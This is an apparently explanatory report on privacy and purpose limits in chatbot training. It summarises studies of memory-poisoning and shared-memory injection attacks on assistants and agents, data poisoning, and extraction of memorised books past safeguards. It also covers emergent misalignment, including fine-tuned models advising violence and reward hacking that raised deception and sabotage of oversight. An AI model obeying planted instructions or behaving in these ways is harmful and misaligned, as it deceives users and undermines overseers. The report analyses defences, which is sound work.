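An attacker can also plant a false memory without changing the model's weights or having an account on the victim's chatbot. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read. The instructions were meant to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand.

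For memories about preferences and behaviour, the attack succeeded in 99.8 percent of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 64.2 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For memories meant to make an agent act, such as sending files somewhere, the figures were 91.5 and 6.5 percent. The researchers also tried 25 successful attacks on each of three public chatbot websites, and 22 to 24 worked on each site.

For the attack to work, the false memory must then surface in a later conversation. False memories about preferences or behaviour surfaced in 90 to 95 percent of conversations on a related subject, but in only 3 to 8 percent of those on an unrelated one. The full attack, from the document to the changed answer, succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related cases and at most 1 percent of unrelated ones.

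In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested agents with five memory systems on long series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. They inserted a malicious instruction once, early on, and counted how often the agents later carried it out. All five systems were vulnerable. When the researchers adapted the instruction to each system, agents obeyed it in 9 to 46 percent of later tasks in the same domain. In four of the systems it also affected tasks in other domains, though less often. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the rate across mixed tasks was 5 percent or less, and agents using Letta, previously the worst affected system, never obeyed the instruction.

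Some agents share one memory among all their users, so an ordinary user can affect how the agent responds to others. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on such agents made only by asking them questions. One attack tried to make a medical agent fetch the wrong patient's records whenever someone asked about a certain patient. Across several agents, 98.2 percent of the attempts to store a malicious record succeeded, and 76.8 percent of the attacks then misled the agent.

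Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory. That seems mistaken, because the setting lets OpenAI train on conversations and doesn't put one user's memories into another's chats.

Defences work better on some models than on others. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside text as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. This cut the attack success rate from 99.8 to 4.6 percent on GPT-5.5, but only from 96.2 to 78.8 percent on DeepSeek V4-Pro. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against malicious instructions do not fully cover memory poisoning.

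### What a purpose limit would have stopped

A limit that the provider enforces in its software would have stopped some of these attacks, but a sentence in a privacy notice would not have stopped any, since attackers don't follow the notice.

| Attack | Enforced limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| False news rated in a coding assistant | Train only on coding feedback | Blocks it, unless the attacker disguises it as code |
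| Insecure code rated in a coding assistant | Train only on coding feedback | None |
| Learned manipulation of susceptible users | Withhold personal background that the task doesn't need | Makes targeting harder, but writing style remains |
| False memory planted by a document | Keep each project's memories separate | Protects unrelated projects only |
| Malicious record in a shared memory | Use each person's records only to serve that person | Blocks it, unless the attacker takes over an account |

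How well purpose limitation protects a coding assistant depends on the attacker's target. If the provider discards all feedback except feedback on programming, an attacker has no obvious way to plant a false report of a market crash. Feedback favoring insecure code would pass the filter because it is about programming. Insecure code was also the only one of the three targets in *LLM Hypnosis* that clearly affected open answers, so the filter would admit the strongest attack while blocking the weaker ones. The false report might still get through inside a request for a program that displays headlines.

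Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the harm from poisoned examples depends on their absolute number rather than their share of the training data. If so, 250 poisoned examples would do about as much harm among a million coding ratings as among a billion ratings of every kind, and removing the unrelated ratings would make the model little more vulnerable to poisoning.

Manipulation is the hardest case for purpose limitation because the users are genuine, their ratings are honest and the provider uses them to improve its answers, as it said it would. Limiting the personal background available to the model would help most where only that background distinguishes susceptible users, since harmful answers would then be worthwhile only with a far larger reward. But there is good reason to tell a therapy chatbot that a user is struggling with addiction. Withholding this might even lead larger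 models to give harmful answers they would otherwise have avoided, although Eshuijs and colleagues' evidence for this is weak.

Poisoned memories rarely affected unrelated conversations in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, so separating memories by project would mostly prevent harm that was already uncommon. Separation matters more for agents, because they sometimes acted on unrelated memories and a single action can do serious damage. The case for a purpose limit is strongest when users share an agent's memory. If the agent used an attacker's records only to serve that attacker, the method of Dong and colleagues would not affect other users.

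### Security as a purpose

Purpose limitation can also conflict with security, since the user-level filtering that worked best in Meta's study of trolls needs a linked history of each account, which is sensitive. The provider has to record which accounts discuss epilepsy to notice that someone keeps promoting a false claim about epilepsy medicine, and that record would include the woman who asked for help with her letter. If she rated ten letters about seizures, a crude filter might even flag her as an attacker, because few other users rate anything similar. Honest people with unusual needs would then have less influence on the model, and the provider would know more about them.

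The provider would need to declare this purpose in more detail than "IT-security purposes". The declaration might be "to find accounts that submit manipulated ratings, using the time, subject and direction of each rating for 60 days". The provider could also keep the record away from the teams that build products, and promise not to train on it or use it for advertising.

The trade-off of the time limit is that if a provider discovers poisoned ratings after deleting the links, it can remove the ones it found but can't trace the attacker's others.

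### Defences and the data they need

Providers have several ways to resist manipulation, and these differ greatly in how much they must know about users.

| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness | Personal data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | One account submitting many ratings | Attackers with many accounts | A count per account |
| Provenance checks | Answers dictated by the prompt, memories planted by documents | Disguised or paraphrased text | The source of each piece of text |
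| Outlier filtering | Coordinated or unusual behaviour | Careful attackers, unusual honest users | A history per account |
| Staged release | Visible faults affecting many people | Backdoors and narrowly targeted harm | Monitoring of the test group |

Of these defenses, rate limits intrude least on privacy. If a provider uses at most five ratings from each account in a training round, an attacker who needs 250 must control 50 accounts. The provider only has to count each account's ratings, and it can reset the count after each round. Differential privacy would bound one account's influence more rigorously, but that protection also weakens as the attacker adds accounts.

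A provenance check identifies where a piece of text came from. In the published *LLM Hypnosis* attack on facts, the prompt contained the false answer that the user then upvoted. A provider could ignore ratings of answers that mostly repeat the prompt, without knowing anything about the user's past. It would lose some honest feedback, such as ratings of light edits to a user's own text, and an attacker could try to evade the check by getting the model to paraphrase. For memory, the equivalent check would record whether a fact came from the user or a document, and require the user's approval before saving anything from a document.

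Outlier filtering compares a person's ratings with their past behaviour or with other people's ratings. *RLNVR* (2025), which trains models on engagement data, measures engagement against each user's own baseline to make coordinated manipulation harder. It leaves better anomaly detection to future work. A simple version for chatbots would subtract each user's average rating, so that someone who upvotes everything has no effect. This would do little against the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, who upvotes false answers and downvotes true ones and so can have an ordinary average. To catch that attacker, the provider would have to examine the content of the ratings, which is the most intrusive form of the check.

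In a staged release, a provider gives an update to a small group before everyone else. This can reveal a general fault, but a backdoor stays hidden unless someone in the group types the trigger. Averages can also hide targeted manipulation. If 2 percent of a test group of 10,000 were susceptible and the model manipulated all of them, it would harm 200 people, and their ratings would make the update look better. The provider therefore needs separate tests for the harms it fears, and should keep the previous weights so it can withdraw the update.

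I would start with rate limits and provenance checks, because neither needs a long history of anyone's conversations. A provider could then link an account's ratings only when those checks flag suspicious activity, instead of keeping a linked record of every user in case one is an attacker. This approach would miss some patient attackers who spread their ratings over many accounts, so a provider whose model writes code for banks or hospitals might reasonably keep more linked records.

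## Experiments on confining what training teaches

A provider that trains a model only on coding feedback may still teach it things unrelated to coding. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that narrow training can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. Others have tried to confine the effects of training by labelling data, reserving part of the model for each kind of data, or switching off abilities that a request doesn't need.

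### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not cause the effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The effect evidently depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself.

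*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned models on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and would also be harder to filter out.

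Training on scores alone can cause the effect. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. A learning loop that rewards bad answers on one subject might therefore cause harm on other subjects.

Ordinary user data are probably less dangerous than these deliberately bad datasets. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. This matters for systems like Cursor's Composer, which learned reward hacks from real use.

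#### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to "personas". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret, and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential feature represented a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

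In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked through one million web documents for the source of the persona features linked to emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened single features in an aligned model, as many as 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a character that the model had already learned from the web.

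Other researchers point to the intent that the training data imply, which fits the harmless educational code, or to the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes one argument about the training process, that a model learns to be misaligned in general more easily than it learns to misbehave on only one task. The starting model matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward.

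#### How much the effect varies

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that nobody can test these explanations against each other while each rests on different models and data. They therefore fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with one procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

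$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If that share rises from 20 to 60 percent, $\Delta$ is 0.5, because the model has moved half of the way to the worst possible result.

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen may have been almost unaffected because of its unusual architecture, in which most layers have components that the fine-tuning did not change.

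The insecure-code dataset produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions commonly used since the first study, but $\Delta$ for discriminatory answers was 0.18. A provider that tested only those eight questions would have missed the change. The original result is less uniform than it first looked, though each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

The effect may also be easier to produce and reverse in some experiments than in practice. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found rapid recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in the training answers' length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

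### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that don't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
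3. A filter discards any answer containing anything but numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Student models sometimes named the teacher's animal. In Nief and colleagues' own tests, which used 10,000 number sequences per dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent.

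The result depended heavily on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which is the width of its two thin matrices and limits how complex a change it can learn. The figure for wolves was 1 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32, and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, differed between training and testing.

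Earlier explanations concern the numbers. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that making one token more probable also raises the probability of unrelated tokens entangled with it. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to the few tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and it vanished when they did not train the student on those tokens. Nief and colleagues add that the adapter acts mainly where the model processes words that appeared in training, such as "Qwen" in its system prompt.

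They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact. This is more reassuring for a provider that updates all of a model's weights than for one that uses adapters and keeps the same system prompt in training and deployment. With a system prompt naming ChatGPT in both stages, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 percent of answers. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

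### Why filtering by topic cannot guarantee a scope

A topic filter checks the subject of each training example, but a scope limits what the finished model does, which also depends on the other examples, the starting model and the training method. A topic filter for a coding assistant would let insecure code through, because it is on topic. The filter in the number experiments was much stricter, allowing only digits and separators, and the trait still passed through.

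User conversations carry both risks in a milder form, because they include bad answers that users liked and text written by a model, whose traits could pass to its successor. Researchers have not shown that ordinary chats have these effects, and Wang and colleagues' results with human-written data suggest that severe cases would be rare. Filtering by topic remains useful because it removes irrelevant personal details and some poisoned feedback, but the provider still has to test the model outside the declared purpose.

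### Purpose labels before training

Database researchers worked on enforcing declared purposes long before chatbots existed. Websites could already publish privacy promises in a machine-readable format called P3P, but nothing made their databases keep those promises. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, proposed attaching purposes to the data and checking them at every request. Their model arranges purposes in a tree, from general to specific. A small tree for the epilepsy letter might look like this:

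- General
  - Service
    - Answer requests
    - Fix faults
  - Training
    - Letter drafting
    - General model
  - Marketing
    - Profiling
    - Advertising

Each item of data carries a set of allowed purposes $A$ and a set of prohibited purposes $P$. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it. Prohibiting one also rules out everything below it and everything above it. The system grants a request for purpose $p$ only if

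$$p \in A^{\downarrow} \quad\text{and}\quad p \notin P^{\updownarrow}$$

where the arrows stand for these extensions down, or up and down, the tree. Suppose the woman allows Service and Training but prohibits General model.

| Purpose stated in the request | Allowed? | Prohibited? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix faults | Yes | No | Granted |
| Letter drafting | Yes | No | Granted |
| General model | Yes | Yes | Refused |
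| Training | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Advertising | No | No | Refused |

The system refuses the request for "Training" because that purpose includes the one she prohibited. An engineer must therefore name a more specific purpose, much as the Article 29 Working Party wanted companies to do. But if the letter's label is vague, allowing General and prohibiting nothing, the system grants every request.

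The model also lets parts of a record carry different labels, so a provider could prohibit all training on the diagnosis but allow it on the request for new hours. To stop employees from stating whatever purpose is convenient, the system checks whether their role permits it. A provider could authorise only the engineers assigned to letter drafting, and only during working hours. An engineer with permission to state that purpose could still lie about it. The journal version, Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, still lets each item carry several purposes along with explicit prohibitions.

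If software overlooks the diagnosis and labels the whole letter as ordinary employment text, the control fails and the diagnosis enters training with everything else. Even a correct label controls only who reads the letter. "Letter drafting" and "General model" are separate branches of the tree, but a provider that trains its shared weights on letters serves both purposes at once.

### Adapters

Detaching an adapter restores the original model exactly, because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. But while the adapter is attached, it can change the model's answers on any subject. All 104 fine-tuned models in Domingues and colleagues' study used adapters, and many became misaligned far outside the subject they were trained on. A private adapter therefore limits who is exposed to side effects, but an owner who trains one on letters may still get strange answers about holidays.

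In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model on general web text, research papers and code, leaving out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained a separate adapter on each missing subject, mixed with some general data. With the relevant adapter attached or detached, the model performed about the same on each subject as separate models trained on filtered data, and training took a fifth of the compute.

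The adapters did not combine well. A model with all four attached did worse in every category than one with only the virology adapter. The adapters also depended on accurate labels. When half the data had no label, the researchers had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text. The base model therefore learned from them, and detaching the adapter removed much less.

Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure what a model retains of subjects that were supposed to be absent. A ratio of 0.85 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 85 percent of its training. When half the labels were missing, the average ratio for these subjects was 0.85, the same as with plain filtering.

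### Gradient routing

Gradient routing reserves part of the model for certain data during training. Training software uses a gradient to calculate how to change each parameter in response to an example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that block some of these changes according to the example's label, so developers can choose which part of the network learns from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the parameters into a small reserved part and a general part, and then proceeds as follows:

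1. For an example labelled as belonging to the restricted subject, the whole model makes its prediction, but the software updates only the reserved part.
2. For an example labelled as general, the software switches the reserved part off, so the general part learns to work alone.
3. For an unlabelled example, training proceeds normally and can update both parts.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero to remove the subject.

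The first test used a 64-million-parameter model and children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. The researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. The leak was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

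whereas with filtering, by definition, all of the overlooked text counts as leaked. Labelled Spanish text had taught the reserved part to handle Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated that part too. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

The second test concerned text that serves two purposes. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with biology as the restricted subject. Medical and chemical articles also contain biology, so a narrow filter leaves some of it in, while a broad filter removes useful medicine and chemistry. Selective gradient masking kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter and removed more biology than either filter. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 percent. Restoring the lost ability took 92 million tokens of further training on biology,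 the same as with the broad filter, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

#### Adding a module for each subject

Roland and colleagues extended routing to several subjects with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module per subject to each layer. For example, text on virology always updates the virology module, and leaving that module out later removes most of what it learned. One training run with four modules yields 16 combinations of subjects. The modules combined better than adapters did, and with half the labels missing, GRAM's compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 instead of 0.85.

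A ratio of 0.60 still reflects considerable skill at predicting virology papers, but much of that is general skill with language, which a model can learn from other text. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, even a model trained without stories on a certain theme reached 0.65 on that theme.

More troubling for purpose limitation, each batch of restricted text in the 800-million-parameter experiment also had a 50 percent chance of updating the shared parameters. This helped the model learn, but it means that removing a module does not remove everything its data taught. If such a module were trained on the letter, the provider could switch off letter drafting and still have shared parameters that the letter had changed. A developer could set that chance to zero, but the model would lose some ability in the restricted subjects.

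GRAM remained comparable to filtered models as the researchers increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They warn that clean separation may be impossible for abilities that overlap substantially. The letter is an example, since explaining why an early shift is harmful requires knowledge of both epilepsy and employment.

### Modules trained by separate owners

FlexOlmo gives a stronger guarantee, because each data owner trains a module without changing the shared model at all. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, start with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each owner receives a copy and trains a new "expert", a replacement for certain blocks of the network, while the public model stays frozen beside it. A router learns when to use the new expert and when the public one. The developers then join all the experts into one model:

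$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} p_i\, M_i(x)$$

For each token, the router chooses the $k$ most suitable experts $M_i$ and weights their outputs by $p_i$. The developers withdraw an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and its row in the router.

The full FlexOlmo model had eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5 but used twice as much computing. A joint model trained with the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo, but half the data, scored 46.3. Separate training therefore somewhat lowered performance when both models used the same data, but not when they used the same amount of computing.

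When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but could still do it, and its performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same. The public model alone had scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system. A user who withdraws data from such a model should therefore not expect it to lose the ability those data improved.

The guarantee covers only what an owner contributed, so copies of that text in other training data remain after the owner withdraws it. If a newspaper withdraws an article that someone had pasted into Reddit, the Reddit expert may still have learned it. The same applies to news that a classifier failed to recognise and left in the public training text. An optional final step, which tunes the whole router on public text resembling each owner's data, also leaves a slight trace of the owner's choices. Without that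 step the model scored 51.3, so a strict guarantee would lower the score by about one point.

An expert can also reveal its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether they could complete the text almost exactly. FlexOlmo did so for 0.7 percent of the documents, and a model trained on the mathematics alone did so for 1.6 percent. A model that was not trained on the documents completed 0.1 percent, because some continuations are easy to guess. The researchers recommend differentially private training for owners with sensitive data.

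Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, a scale that suits a publisher or a hospital network but not one person with a few letters. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces the full-sized experts with low-rank adapters, which would reduce the resources each module needs. A chatbot provider could more plausibly train one expert for each declared purpose, shared by everyone who agreed to that purpose. If one user withdrew, the provider would have to retrain that expert, but not the whole model.

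### Least privilege when the model is used

Computer security has a principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply this to a model's internal computation. They replace selected weight matrices with an ordered sum of simple pieces, of which the model may use only the first $g$:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

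A monitor checks each request, an allocator sets $g$, and an enforcer switches off the remaining pieces. Switching off pieces of an ordinary model ruins it, so in every training step the researchers fine-tune the model both at full size and at a randomly chosen smaller size.

The tests used three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and simple puzzles, such as whether one string of letters contains another. On that puzzle, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right almost every time with all 896 pieces and 78 percent of the time with 56 pieces. With an allocator that started with few pieces and added more whenever the model's confidence was low, it was right 90 percent of the time and used 178 pieces on average.

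Rauba and colleagues also searched for layers to cut down in order to suppress a whole subject. They found settings that lowered the same model's accuracy on chemistry exam questions, or on chemistry and biology together, with little loss in other subjects. To check whether cutting a model down removes an ability or only hides it, they told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of solving a bracket puzzle. A simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activations when many pieces were active, but not when 64 or fewer were. With 64 or fewer, the model also became worse at the puzzle when asked normally. This is good evidence of real suppression, but only for one puzzle.

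The allocator would need a different rule to enforce a purpose. Adding capacity when the model is unsure gives hard questions more capacity whether or not they fall within the declared purpose. Rauba and colleagues suggest that allocators could also use a person's location or online behaviour, but the privacy safeguard would then depend on collecting more personal data. A simpler rule would fix the capacity for each product, so that a letter-drafting tool never had access to the full model.

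Mixed purposes are a problem here too. To draft the woman's letter, the model needs to understand that poor sleep can trigger seizures, but an employer could use the same knowledge to guess her illness from her emails. Suppression is also reversible by design, since the full weights remain on the provider's servers. The researchers warn that clever prompts or further training may recover the suppressed knowledge. If a provider trains on data it promised not to use, the method can limit what the model does with that training but can't undo it.

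### Curated data and real conversations

None of these experiments tested confinement on conversations with a deployed chatbot.

| Method | Largest model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters for each subject | 5 billion parameters | Web text, code and research papers sorted by subject |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Bilingual children's stories, Wikipedia |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Web text, code and research papers sorted by subject |
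| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | Public datasets standing in for private ones |
| Least privilege | 1 billion | Puzzles, general text, exam questions |

FlexOlmo's Reddit expert comes closest to testing whether what a model learns from real users can be confined. Real people wrote the posts it was trained on, but they wrote them for each other, and the researchers filtered them for quality. Schneider and colleagues tested personal adapters for four synthetic users. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real conversations but didn't try to confine what the model learned.

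Real chats would be harder to label than Wikipedia articles, which have fairly stable subjects. A person may mention an illness halfway through a question about a spreadsheet. Even for published documents, labeling can be inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the relevant texts, but only 44 percent of the texts it flagged were relevant. Routing tolerates missing labels much better than filtering does, so it may suit chats well.

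Selective gradient masking and GRAM confine what a model learns in pre-training, but providers usually learn from users later, in fine-tuning and preference tuning. Roland and colleagues do not know whether those later stages would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also measured knowledge of whole subjects, and a model could lose most of its knowledge of neurology but still remember one woman's diagnosis.

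A more direct test would train a separate module for each declared purpose, using rated conversations from people who had agreed to take part. Researchers would plant a few invented diagnoses in the chats. They could then switch off each module and check whether the model had lost the skill that module taught, whether it could still reveal the diagnoses, and whether its behaviour on unrelated subjects had changed.

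## Limiting and removing traces of user data in shared weights

Switching off a module does not remove what the rest of the model has learned from user data. A provider can limit how much the shared weights learn from any one person during training, or try to remove a person's influence afterwards. Limiting provides a mathematical guarantee but somewhat reduces performance. Removal is closer to what most people mean by deletion, but it is much less reliable.

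### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if training made that passage unusually probable. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models despite the models' safeguards.

A capable model can guess the endings of many sentences, so reproducing a text does not by itself prove memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on thousands of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and others written after training ended. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model completed the next 10 exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer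 ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent for training passages and at most 0.04 percent for newer ones.

Much of what a model memorises is also impractical to extract. By the same kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts at each passage would recover only 12.3 percent of the book word for word. The model had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data.

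Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, and a famous novel appears on the web many times, in copies and quotations. The epilepsy letter would appear once, so a model would probably not recite it. But an employer would need only a name and a diagnosis. Failing to extract the letter also would not show that it can't be extracted, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a different prompt might succeed. A guarantee that holds whatever an attacker tries would protect the letter writer better.

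### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy compares training with a person's data and training without them. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in this way and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. The formula means that including the person cannot make any result much more likely or, because $D$ and $D'$ can be swapped, much less likely. Researchers call $\varepsilon$ the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

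Suppose $\delta$ is zero, and an observer initially sees a 1 percent chance that the provider trained on the letter writer's data. However the observer studies the model, the odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.99}$$

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest probability the observer can reach |
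|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the observer learns almost nothing, whereas at $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee allows the observer to become nearly certain. These are upper bounds, and a real attack may reveal far less, but a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating its privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, still promises very little.

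The guarantee also depends on how much of a person's data it covers. *Giskard* (2026) distinguishes sample-level privacy, which protects a single record, from user-level privacy, which protects all of one user's records. If the woman discussed her epilepsy in 20 chats, a privacy budget of 1 per chat could add up to 20 for her. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that per-example protection is uneven when some users contribute more than others. The people who confide in a chatbot most often would therefore get the weakest protection.

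### Training with a privacy budget

The usual method changes how training software turns data into adjustments of the weights. For protection per user, each round works as follows:

1. The software picks a random group of users and calculates the update $g_i$ that each user's data would make to the weights.
2. It clips any update longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrinking it to that length.
3. It adds up the clipped updates, adds random noise $z$ in proportion to $C$, and divides by the expected number of users $m$.
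4. It applies the result to the model, and a separate calculation tracks how much of the privacy budget the rounds have used so far.

In symbols,

$$\bar g_i = g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right),\qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

If the clipping limit $C$ is 1 and the letter would produce an update of length 12, clipping shrinks that update to a twelfth of its size. The added noise then hides whether the letter was in the data. The model still learns a habit that thousands of users teach it, because their updates point the same way and add up, while the noise stays the same size however many people take part. The method therefore works best with very large groups.

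Protecting whole users requires more noise than protecting single examples. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) capped how many examples each user could contribute. A high cap requires more noise, and a low one discards data. A model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned this way on two public datasets, did better than the same model without fine-tuning. Picking whole users at random usually worked better than picking single examples and adding enough noise to cover a user's full contribution.

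For ratings, a provider can apply the method to the reward model alone. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) does this and derives the chatbot from the private reward model. The privacy guarantee extends to the chatbot as long as later training uses no more private data. Meta's system would not meet that condition, because it also took reinforcement learning prompts from real traffic. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) found that methods designed for single ratings perform poorly at protecting users, and proposes a better one. However, the proposed method protects only the label, in this case the thumbs-up, so the letter would remain exposed.

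### Keyboards

Differential privacy has been most successful in products with tiny models. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, suggests words using models that learn from what people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 20 deployed models with formal privacy guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes a similar approach for the SwiftKey keyboard.

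Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present Gboard's newest system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. They state budgets in zCDP, a different unit in which lower numbers also mean stronger protection. The new English model used a budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. By a standard conversion at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this lowered $\varepsilon$ from about 8.3 to about 4.7. Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 4.7 could still raise the observer's suspicion from 1 percent to about 52 percent. In a test with 3.5 million devices per group, people typed equally fast and corrected suggestions equally often with both models.

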